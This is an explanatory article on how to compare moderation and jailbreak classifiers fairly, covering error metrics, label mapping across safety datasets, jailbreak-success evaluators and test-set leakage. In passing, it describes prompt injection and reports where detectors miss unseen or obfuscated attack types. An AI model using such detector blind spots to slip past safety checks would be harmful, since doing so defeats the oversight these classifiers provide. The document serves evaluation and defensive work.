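# Comparing content moderation and jailbreak classifiers: held-out metrics, subgroup slices and reproducible test harnesses

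## What moderation and jailbreak classifiers do, and how their errors are counted

A moderation classifier decides whether a text breaks a content policy. The text can be a comment under a news article, a prompt typed into a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply. A jailbreak detector decides only whether a prompt is an attempt to get around a language model's safety rules. A positive decision, that a text is unsafe or an attack, is called a flag. The company running the classifier can then block the message, hold it for a human reviewer, or investigate the account that sent it.

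Comparing two moderation or jailbreak classifiers takes some care because their inputs and outputs differ, and a single summary number can reflect very different mistakes.

### What goes in and what comes out

A toxicity scorer takes a short text and returns a number. The best-known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the toxicity score is uncalibrated, so 0.8 does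 not mean that 80% of comments with that score are toxic. They also object that Perspective scores each text without the surrounding thread or any information about the speaker. Detoxify, a set of open models from the company Unitary, also returns one score per label but runs on the user's own machine.

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a common example, and the page *Llama Guard* in Mozilla.ai's documentation describes version 3. Software puts the user's prompt, and the assistant's reply if there is one, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, but gives no score. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns three yes/no verdicts: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether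 the reply is harmful. The *WildGuard* page in the same documentation notes that this model doesn't give a score either. Judging a prompt and judging a reply are different tasks even for one model, and *Exstill* (2026), which compares six guards on the same items, lists the results separately.

Llama Guard's categories come with the model. The alternative is to give a language model a written policy along with the text to classify. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this and released it as a research preview in two sizes (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The developer supplies the policy and chooses whether the model returns a bare 0 or 1, a category label, or a decision with a short rationale. Changing the policy requires no retraining. However, OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better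 on its own task.

General-purpose language models can also do this job without being trained as classifiers. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six of them a multiple-choice question about whether to flag each text, and used the probability each model gave to "flag" as its score. This works only when those probabilities are available. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini does not provide them, so Hu had only its verdict and stated confidence.

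Hosted moderation services run on the provider's machines. OpenAI's takes text or images and returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, and a score from 0 to 1 for each category. In the sample output in OpenAI's *Moderation*, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails without any score-based metrics, partly because some hosted services, such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, provide no score.

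Jailbreak detectors differ mostly in what they examine. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) surveys earlier work on filters for known patterns, prompt classifiers, detectors of unusual inputs, detectors that inspect the reply, and methods that use the model's internal state. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small text classifier that predicts both the category of harm and the jailbreak strategy, then uses fixed rules to combine the predictions into one verdict.

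The internal methods use activations, the numbers that a language model computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. It adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe returns a score and flags the text if the score is above a set value. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined probes with a classifier that takes the prompt and reply together as input.

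Both teams trained their systems to detect harm, with jailbreaks as the hard cases. A harm detector should flag an undisguised harmful request and a jailbreak detector should not, and each would be correct by its own definition.

### Four outcomes and the numbers built on them

For example, a test set might contain 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The other 900 are benign, meaning they are labeled "not harmful" and any flag on them is an error. A classifier flags 80 of the harmful messages and 45 of the benign ones. Each message falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and whether it was flagged, and the table of these cells is called the confusion matrix.

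| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives (misses) | 100 |
| Benign | 45 false positives (false alarms) | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (80/100, or 0.80). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags (45/900, or 0.05). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80/125, or 0.64). FPR and precision are easy to confuse. The same 45 errors make up 5% of benign items but 36% of all flags.

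F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Here it is 160/225. The formula leaves out the 855 true negatives and gives misses and false alarms equal weight. F1 and precision also change with prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful (here 10%), even if TPR and FPR stay the same.

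When a classifier returns a score, someone has to pick a threshold, the value above which a score becomes a flag. The pair of 0.05 and 0.80 is the classifier's operating point at one threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so TPR and FPR both rise or stay the same. Llama Guard returns a written verdict, so it has only one operating point unless the tester extracts the probabilities behind the word "unsafe".

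AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and the operating point settles only some of them:

- In 80 × 855 = 68,400 pairs the harmful message is above the threshold and the benign one is not, so the order is right.
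- In 20 × 45 = 900 pairs the order is wrong.
- In the remaining 20,700 pairs both messages are on the same side of the threshold, and the order could go either way.

This classifier's AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99. We can infer little about a system's AUROC from its performance at one threshold, or vice versa.

These numbers mean little unless they come from held-out data, which are test items that nobody used to train the classifier or to choose its threshold, prompt or settings. Otherwise, the classifier may score well only because it was trained or tuned on the same items. Kramár and colleagues used three datasets with no prompts in common. They trained on the first, set the threshold on the second and reported errors on the third.

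A slice is a subset of the test data whose examples share a property, such as language or source, and whose metrics are computed separately. Suppose that 60 of the 900 benign messages mention a religion, and that 15 of the 45 false alarms fall on those 60. The FPR is 0.25 on that slice and about 0.04 on the other 840 benign messages. The overall FPR of 0.05 does not show this difference.

### Two harms and one accuracy figure

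Misses and false alarms hurt different people. A miss leaves a threat visible to its target, or lets a dangerous request reach the model. A false alarm silences someone who did nothing wrong and, as Hu notes, adds to human reviewers' workload. The model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the Detoxify models, warns that the model will probably classify a comment with swearing in it as toxic whatever its tone, even if the writer is joking at their own expense, and that this could work against already vulnerable minorities. With a chatbot, a false alarm may block a student who asks how a famous data breach happened.

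Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and it does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. In the example it is (80 + 855)/1,000, or 0.935. A second classifier that flags only 45 of the same messages, 40 harmful and 5 benign, also makes 65 errors and so has the same accuracy, but it lets 60 of the 100 harmful messages through. A classifier that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.90.

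Real systems with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. In Hu's test, which gave every model the same items, about half of them harmful, Google's Gemma-2-9B had an accuracy of 0.827 and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini 0.847. Gemma flagged 27% of the benign items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. Llama-3.1-8B flagged the most benign items (85%), and OLMo-2-7B missed the most harmful ones (54%).

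Classifiers with similar results on harmful content can differ in how often they flag harmless content. *Exstill*'s own model, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, scores within a point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on harmful content but flags 9.8% of harmless content, less than half Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's rate.

Accuracy is unambiguous when every test item is benign, because it then equals 1 minus the false positive rate. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) includes such a test, with harmless prompts that sound alarming, like a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard scored 77%, so it flagged 23% of them. Llama Guard 3 and 4 scored 95% and 93%, but they scored lower than WildGuard on test sets that mix harmful and benign items.

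Researchers disagree about which error should count for more. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, consider misses the greater risk and rank 14 guards by recall. Qwen Guard comes first with 0.84, but it also wrongly flags 46% of the safe items, according to their confusion matrix, which would make it unusable in front of most chatbots. Kramár and colleagues instead weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses when choosing a threshold, because they almost never want to flag an ordinary request.

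The second view is easier to defend for a product with many users, and Anthropic's figures are consistent with it. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. These are flag rates, the share of all messages flagged (12.5% in the example of 1,000), not FPRs, which would require labeled traffic. When harmful messages are rare, though, the FPR cannot be much higher than the flag rate.

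### From a message to a published number

To compare classifiers, someone first collects messages and labels them. Each classifier processes the same messages and returns a score or, in some cases, only a verdict. A threshold turns the scores into flags, and a metric turns the flags and labels into a number. Slicing repeats the count on parts of the data. The report should record the choice made at every step.

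A change at any link can change the result, including links outside the classifier. Suppose a second reviewer decides that 10 of the 45 false alarms were harmful after all. The classifier and its 125 flags are the same, but its precision rises from 0.64 to 0.72, its TPR rises from 0.80 to 0.82, and its FPR falls from 0.05 to 0.04.

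## Mapping different labels and policies onto one task

Two classifiers can label the same message differently because one is less accurate or because they apply different policies. A test can compare their accuracy only if both use the same definition of "harmful".

An early OpenAI experiment shows how much the labeling policy matters when comparing classifiers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's moderation model with Perspective API by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds (higher is better). On texts that OpenAI had labeled under its own policy, OpenAI's model scored higher in every category that both systems covered, including violence (0.74 to 0.52). On comments with Jigsaw's labels, Perspective scored higher on four of five labels, including threats (0.75 to 0.61).

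Policies can differ on whether an entire topic is harmful. The BeaverTails dataset from Peking University counts "Controversial Topics, Politics" as a type of harm. The Arabic benchmark *SalamahBench* (2026) treats topics like human rights and economic policy as harmless unless the text has harmful intent. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) states that its guard model's categories encode one deployment policy, and that some, including politics and religion, are normative rather than technical.

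### The common test sets

Researchers reuse a small number of test sets, which differ widely. Besides OpenAI's set, they include ToxicChat (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *ToxicChat*), BeaverTails (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *BeaverTails*), NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025, *Aegis2.0*) and WildGuard's own dataset, WildGuardMix. HarmBench and JailbreakBench mainly test whether jailbreaks work on chatbots, but researchers also use their requests to test classifiers.

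| Test set | Unit judged | Source of items | Labeled by | Labels | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompt | Users of a public chatbot demo | Four researchers, after an automatic filter | Toxic or not, jailbreak or not | 7% toxic, 2% jailbreaks |
| OpenAI moderation set | Single text | Web pages and model-written text | Annotators following OpenAI's policy | Eight overlapping categories | About a third harmful |
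| WildGuardMix | Prompt and reply, separately | Mostly model-written | People (test part), GPT-4 (training part) | Harmful prompt, refusal, harmful reply | Just under half of test prompts harmful |
| Aegis 2.0 | Conversation, later split into prompt and reply | Prompts from older safety datasets, model-written replies | 12 annotators, plus language models for replies | 12 core and 9 finer categories, "safe", "needs caution" | Roughly balanced |
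| BeaverTails | Prompt and reply together | Provocative questions, replies from Alpaca-7B | Over 70 crowdworkers | 14 overlapping categories | 55% unsafe |
| HarmBench | Request | Researchers | Researchers | Harm categories | All harmful |
| JailbreakBench | Request | Researchers and older benchmarks | Researchers | Ten harm categories | Half harmful |

To save work, Lin and colleagues let Perspective API screen ToxicChat's prompts and treated those with very low scores as non-toxic, without reading them. In a trial, this missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts. Testing Perspective on prompts it had labeled itself would be circular, so they computed their metrics only on prompts that a person had labeled. BeaverTails has 333,963 rows but 99,734 different question-reply pairs. Several crowdworkers labeled each pair, so a tester has to combine their votes before counting anything.

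### From native labels to flags

The first step is to choose whether to judge the prompt, the reply, or both together. Ji and colleagues argue for judging the pair. Their scheme labels a harmful question and a reply that defuses it as safe together, and they worry that blocking on the question alone would turn away many people whom a good answer could help. However, a filter that runs before the chatbot answers can judge only the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues also note that deployed guard models need to judge each turn, especially to tell a refusal from a harmful reply.

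The labelled unit should therefore match the text that the classifier checks in the product. If a tester scores a prompt filter against BeaverTails's labels, each harmful question it flags counts as a false alarm when the chatbot handled the question well. Aegis 2.0 has separate labels for prompts and replies, but its annotators judged whole conversations. Ghosh and colleagues used that judgment as the prompt's label. When the conversation was judged unsafe, three language models voted on whether the reply was unsafe too.

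The next step is to translate each classifier's own categories into "flag" or "do not flag". *Lost in Localization* (2025) includes a translation table for 11 guardrails, and few of the categories match neatly. OpenAI's "harassment" becomes "insults", while its "harassment/threatening" becomes "violence". Markov and colleagues had no Perspective score for sexual content in general, so they used the highest of its scores for sexually explicit text, profanity and flirtation. This rule can count ordinary swearing as sexual content, and they marked such results as approximate.

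The mapping also needs a rule for labels between safe and unsafe. Aegis 2.0 (Ghosh et al.) labels ambiguous cases "needs caution" and leaves users to decide whether to block them. Counting these cases as harmful suits a children's app, while a research tool can treat them as benign. The tester should decide before seeing any results, since either choice can favor one of the classifiers.

An alternative to translating labels is to relabel the items. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined items from nine safety datasets under 15 categories and found that direct mapping introduced mismatches and noise. They had three language models relabel all 32,460 items and accepted a label only if all three agreed. People settled the other 12,327 items (38%). That share overstates the disagreement about safety, because the models also had to agree on the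 exact categories. Relabeling applies the same policy to every item, but it is expensive, and all three models can make the same mistake.

Mo and colleagues' results also support comparing safe/unsafe flags rather than categories. Llama Guard 3 (8B) could already detect much of the harm, but it had not been trained on the 15 categories. Without further training, it correctly labeled 70% of items as safe or unsafe, but its average F1 across the categories was only 0.04. Training on their data raised these scores to 88% and 0.69.

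### Harms outside a classifier's policy

The third step is to exclude items outside a classifier's policy. Suppose a narrow classifier covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the same four types as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. We test it on 1,000 harmful items labeled with BeaverTails's 14 categories. Of these, 400 have at least one of the four covered types, and 600 involve only other harms, such as fraud or privacy violations. The narrow classifier flags 340 of the 400 and 60 of the 600. A broad classifier covering all 14 types flags 320 of the 400 and 420 of the 600.

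| Harmful items counted | Narrow classifier's TPR | Broad classifier's TPR |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| The 400 with a covered type | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 500, if discrimination counts as hate | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The narrow classifier looks far worse than the broad one on the full set and slightly better on the harms it was built for. The last row shows how much the result depends on how one label is mapped. BeaverTails has separate categories for hate speech and discrimination. Suppose 100 of the 600 items involve discrimination, and the narrow classifier flags 30 of them while the broad one flags 75. If the tester decides that "hate" includes discrimination, these items count and the broad classifier is ahead again. Testers could realistically face this choice, since Ji and colleagues found that the two categories often occur together, and Mo and colleagues merged them.

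Whether to count items outside a classifier's policy depends on the purpose of the comparison. A bank that needs protection against fraud should count every fraud item a classifier misses, even if the classifier's documentation doesn't cover fraud. Someone who wants to know which of two classifiers is better at recognizing hate and violence should count only items that both policies cover. A report can give both numbers and list the excluded categories.

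Relabeling uncovered items as benign, instead of excluding them, can raise a classifier's measured FPR. Suppose the set also has 1,000 benign items and each classifier flags 50 of them, for an FPR of 0.05. If the tester relabels the 600 uncovered items as benign, the narrow classifier's FPR rises to 110/1,600, or 0.07. The broad classifier's rises to 470/1,600, or 0.29, because the tester now counts its correct flags as false alarms. Relabeling makes sense only if the product allows that content.

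Testers cannot exclude prompts by category if the test set has no category labels. ToxicChat's only labels are "toxic" and "jailbreak", so someone who wants to remove sexual content, for example, would have to read the prompts.

The last step is to audit a sample by hand. Markov and colleagues found random samples a poor use of auditors' time, because most items are benign and nearly everyone agrees on them. Instead, for each category, they took ten items that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that their model considered probably harmful. An auditor then labeled all 20, which revealed both items wrongly marked as harmful and harmful items that the annotators had missed. When comparing classifiers, the tester should draw the second group from items that any of them flagged. If only one classifier were used, the audit would mainly correct the labels that classifier disagrees with. Twenty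 items are enough to catch a badly mapped category, but not to measure an error rate of a few percent.

### Labels from written policies

Most test sets start from a list of harms that researchers drew up. Kang and colleagues instead built PolyGuard from over 150 policy documents, so that its labels would reflect rules organizations actually have. The documents cover eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation such as the EU's AI Act.

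A software agent collected the documents, and GPT-4o helped extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from them. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that break a given rule, and a model wrote a safe counterpart on the same topic for each example. This gives PolyGuard many difficult benign items, whereas XSTest, a hand-written set with a similar purpose, has only a few hundred prompts. PolyGuard has over 100,000 items, including statements, questions, instructions and conversations.

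The 19 guardrails' results varied widely by domain. IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) had an F1 of 0.90 on finance and 0.80 on law. OpenAI's older text-only moderation service scored 0 on both, and Azure scored 0 on finance and 0.01 on law. Coverage probably explains much of this gap, since neither service has a category for insider trading or forged evidence. But Azure also scored only about 0.2 on social media, where its policy should cover more of the rules, so coverage may not explain all of it.

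Newer models covered more risks but did not improve on every risk that older models already covered. On Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for Llama Guard 4, but F1 on hate speech fell from 0.78 to 0.73 between versions 3 and 4. In the social media domain, the guardrails' average precision was 0.70 and their average recall was 0.48, so they missed about half of the violations.

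Kang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not always better, partly because the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8B version (0.49 versus 0.42). This comparison is misleading because the small model's F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.5 in nearly every domain. About half of PolyGuard's items are unsafe, so flagging items at random would give about the same precision.

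PolyGuard's main weakness is that each item's label comes from the instruction used to generate it. If a model was told to write something that breaks a rule and failed to do so, the item is still labeled unsafe. Another weakness is that most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

### Request, attack and reply

Test sets for jailbreaks often mix up three targets: a harmful request, an attack wrapped around a request, and a harmful reply. Each can occur without at least one of the others.

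| Case | Harmful request | Attack | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for help with fraud, chatbot refuses | Yes | No | No |
| Same request inside a jailbreak, chatbot refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same request inside a jailbreak, chatbot helps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooking question inside a jailbreak, chatbot answers | No | Yes | No |

A jailbreak detector should flag every case except the plain harmful request. A classifier for harmful prompts should flag every case except the cooking question, and a reply classifier should flag only the case where the chatbot helps. A perfect jailbreak detector would therefore flag none of HarmBench's plain requests, so its true positive rate (TPR) on them would be 0 if the tester used "harmful" as the label.

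Existing labels often combine these targets. Ghosh and colleagues count a jailbreak attempt as an unsafe prompt even if its content would otherwise be safe. In ToxicChat, jailbreaks count as toxic but also have their own label, so they can be separated from other toxic prompts. Lin and colleagues trained the same small model on several older toxicity datasets and tested it on ToxicChat. After training on Jigsaw's comments, it caught 19% of toxic prompts but only 5% of jailbreaks. After training on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it caught 61% of toxic prompts and 80% of jailbreaks, though only a fifth of its flags were correct. How well a classifier detects toxicity is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects jailbreaks.

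### Judging whether a jailbreak worked

Jailbreak researchers use automated evaluators to decide whether an attack succeeded. An evaluator takes the original request and the reply as input and classifies whether the reply fulfills the request, which is a narrower criterion than whether the reply is harmful. A reply full of insults may not answer a request that a politely worded reply answers completely.

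*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on two human-labeled datasets. HarmBench's evaluator is a trained classifier. The other five use a language model as the judge, and Mu used the same model for all of them. JailbreakBench produces a single verdict, and JailbreakRadar checks three criteria. StrongREJECT scores refusals as zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, while JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the reply before judging them.

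JailbreakQR, the first set, has 400 request-reply pairs labeled "failed", "partially successful" or "successful". Mu counted partial success as success. JADES matched the human labels on 92.3% of pairs, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1, at 0.81. JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies without explicit refusals, and people judged 73 of them successful. JADES again had the highest agreement with the human labels, at 95.2%, and a false positive rate of 3.9%. StrongREJECT was second with 93.0% agreement. JailbreakBench matched the labels on 85.5% of replies, but people had judged a third of the replies it marked successful to be failures.

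*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had reported very different results on JailMeter-Eva. It used GPT-4o-mini as the judge where possible. The false positive rates below follow from the paper's other figures.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | 1.9% | 0.94 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 80.3% | 84.9% | 21.0% | 0.66 |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 25.7% | 3.3% | 0.38 |
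| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% | 90.7% | 0.38 |
| Refusal keywords, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last method classified nothing as a success, so its accuracy equals the share of failures in the set. JailbreakRadar did poorly largely because it counts incomplete or indirect help as success, whereas JailMeter-Eva's labels require a complete answer.

Huang and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.38 for StrongREJECT on this set, while Mu reported 0.85. The judge model is the most likely reason for the gap. Huang and colleagues found that StrongREJECT's recall fell to zero with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and that JailMeter's F1 ranged from 0.13 to 0.94 depending on the model. Missing verdicts may also have contributed, because StrongREJECT's reported TPR matches 18 out of 70 successes but no whole number out of 73.

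JailMeter's lead deserves some skepticism because its developers built the test set, JailMeter-Eva, around their own definition of success. They also compared values for one of JailMeter's settings on 200 of the 330 test items, although that setting made little difference. In Mu's comparison, JADES beat JailMeter on both JailMeter-Eva and JailbreakQR. JADES's developers built JailbreakQR, so its first place on JailMeter-Eva is more convincing.

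### When annotators disagree

All of these metrics treat the human label as correct, but annotators often disagree. Agreement was 96% on prompts in ToxicChat's trial round, 82% on safety labels in BeaverTails and about 74% in Aegis 2.0.

Raw agreement is hard to compare between sets, because people agree more often by chance when nearly everything is benign. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

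Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two people who each flag 7% of prompts at random will agree on 87% of them. If the published agreement rates of 96% for ToxicChat's trial and 82% for BeaverTails are for pairs of annotators, the kappas are about 0.71 and 0.63, which are much closer together than the raw rates. Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 among three annotators on 100 JailMeter-Eva items. Agreement was probably easier there because the question was narrow: whether a reply fully answers the request.

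Markov and colleagues treat disagreement between raters mostly as a sign of vague instructions. They held regular sessions on borderline cases and added examples and finer categories to their guidelines. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) argues that some disagreement reflects real differences between people, which a single label hides. The researchers had 637 people from 30 demographic groups rate 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts for harm. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa, but they had deliberately chosen images on which earlier raters were split.

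Differences between groups were modest. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, and a Black rater gave a higher one than a white rater with probability 0.57. These gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful others would find the image.

These two views fit different tasks. Whether a text breaks a written policy often has a definite answer, and better instructions help people find it. Rastogi and colleagues asked people how harmful they found something, and there is no reason to expect everyone to give the same answer. Labeling toxicity is closer to this second task than labeling, say, stolen credit card numbers is.

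Annotator disagreements are usually settled by majority vote, which gives a 2–1 split the same weight as a unanimous decision. Two classifiers whose scores are a point apart may differ only in how they label split items. Dropping those items makes the labels more reliable, but also removes the borderline cases where classifiers differ most. Lin and colleagues discussed each conflict until they agreed, which is practical for four researchers but not for 70 crowdworkers. Where individual votes are available, a tester can keep every item and report results separately for unanimous and split votes. If one classifier leads only on the split items, its lead depends on who the annotators were.

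## Keeping test data separate from training data

A held-out score estimates how well a classifier will do on new texts of the same kind as the test items. The estimate is too high if those items, or close variants of them, leaked into training or tuning. Even without leakage, the score is a poor guide to performance on texts of a different kind.

### How test items leak

The most obvious kind of leak is contamination, where test items appear in the training data. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data included 899 of the 900 test items in PL-Guard, a Polish benchmark. The developers had used the test split as a training source, partly because it was so carefully annotated, and noticed the mistake only when they audited their sources. They then excluded PL-Guard from their results.

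Partial overlap is harder to notice. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* screened its training data against several test sets, including Aegis 2.0. A later audit still found overlap with 21.3% of Aegis 2.0's 1,964 test prompts, including 176 word-for-word copies. The overlap was 3.2% for ToxicChat, which was not used in the screening. The stage that supplied most of the training data removed only exact copies of at least 40 characters, because a stricter rule had removed too many harmless Russian examples on similar topics.

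Near-duplicates and shared templates can leak information even when no item appears twice. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) built 5,441 prompts from templates and trained a small language model to detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to override the developer's. The detector scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool held out for testing, but about 70% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. On a separate test set with new documents, new wording and three attack types absent from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66% that flagging every prompt would have scored.

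The repeated openings probably explain little of this drop. In repeat runs, the detector caught all 323 attacks of types in its training data, even though the wording was new. All its misses were attacks of unseen types, and it caught only 18% of the obfuscated prompts.

The third leak is tuning on the test set, which includes choosing a language model judge's instruction by its test score. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four instructions with the same model. Depending on the instruction, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of injections hidden in outside material such as emails, and flagged between 0.5% and 18.9% of benign prompts.

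Choosing the version with the best test score inflates the reported score, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, are tested on the same 200 items. Chance moves each score by about 2 points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average. Choosing on separate data, as Kramár and colleagues did with their threshold, avoids this problem, though a threshold set on one population may still fail on another.

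### Finding duplicates

The tester should deduplicate the data before splitting it. This means pooling all the datasets, grouping items that are too similar, and putting each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. If someone else trained the classifier, the tester can only remove test items that match its known training sources.

The first pass converts the text to lower case, makes the spacing consistent, and then looks for exact copies. *Baszta* used this method and notes that it would miss near-duplicates. A minimum length avoids counting greetings and other short messages that match by chance.

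The second pass looks for fuzzy matches. One method splits each text into overlapping runs of three words and measures the share that also occurs in a training item. For example, "please summarize the quarterly report in three short bullet points" has eight such runs. Changing "quarterly" to "annual" leaves five of them unchanged (63%), and also changing "short" to "brief" leaves only two (25%). Some stages of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*'s pipeline used a cutoff of 50%, which would miss the second rewording even though it means nearly the same thing as the original.

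Shared wrappers cause the opposite problem by making different items look alike. Fomin's data include 10,114 attempts to extract a password, all with the same system prompt. A tester should strip such text before comparing items. If the templates are known, all items built from the same template belong in the same group.

The third pass compares the underlying requests, because two jailbreak prompts can share few words and still ask for the same thing. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) found an attack family in a published test collection whose prompts all made the same request and differed mainly in the attack text. They rebuilt the family with 850 different requests. A high detection rate on the original family might have reflected one easily recognized request.

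Some datasets, such as *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), store the original request with each attack prompt, so a tester can group prompts by that field. Without such a field, the tester can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This comparison needs a carefully chosen similarity cutoff. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) warns that security texts tend to have similar embeddings anyway, which can inflate estimates of contamination. It helps to measure the similarity of unrelated pairs first and to have a person check suspected matches.

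Similar items with opposite labels should both stay in the dataset, on the same side of the split. JailbreakBench, for example, pairs each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic. Deleting either one would remove a useful test of whether a classifier reacts only to the topic.

Finally, the tester can score the classifier with and without the overlapping items. A large drop means that the duplicates inflated the score. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-scan classifiers, warns that people often mistake an unchanged score for proof that the benchmark was sound. The training data may still contain paraphrases of the test items, discussions of them and synthetic data based on them, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026). Hu's *Safety-Flag* reports overlapping test sets separately, so readers can at least see the difference.

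### Splits from weak to strong

The order below is approximate. A private set of easy prompts may be a weaker test than a public set of unfamiliar attacks.

| Split | What stays out of training | What a good score supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Randomly chosen items | The classifier can handle more of the same data | Templates, sources and attacks appear on both sides |
| By source dataset | One whole dataset at a time | It can handle data that another team collected | Other datasets may resemble or copy the missing one |
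| By attack family | Every prompt from one method | It can catch an unfamiliar attack | A close relative may remain in training |
| By date | Everything after a cutoff | It can handle what came next | New datasets reuse old items |
| Private set | Unpublished items | Its developers did not train on these items | Outsiders cannot check labels or difficulty |

Fomin measured how much a random split can inflate a classifier's score, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 under a random split. The AUROC fell to 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing, which leaves out one dataset at a time, trains on the rest and tests on the missing one. With three other language models, the drop was between 8 and 17 points. The AUROC was still 0.997 on official test splits, because those splits came from the same sources as the training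 data.

Many of these datasets are entirely harmful or entirely benign, so a probe can predict a prompt's label by recognizing the style of its dataset, such as the Enron emails. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. The problem also affects datasets with both labels. When a dataset split evenly between harmful and benign prompts was left out of training, accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

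Testing on a left-out dataset can still be too lenient. About 10.5% of Fomin's items, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset, so copies of some test items stayed in the training data. For the three other language models, Fomin also chose which layer to read by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, a mild form of tuning on the test data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) summarizes a stricter evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets and fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate before leaving any dataset out.

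Data held out from one model may not be new to another model in the same study. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) held out each of 13 datasets in turn to test "correctness models", which predict whether a guard model's decision is right. It did not retrain the three guard models, which may have been trained on any of the 13 datasets, so their average accuracies of 58% to 69% are not held-out results.

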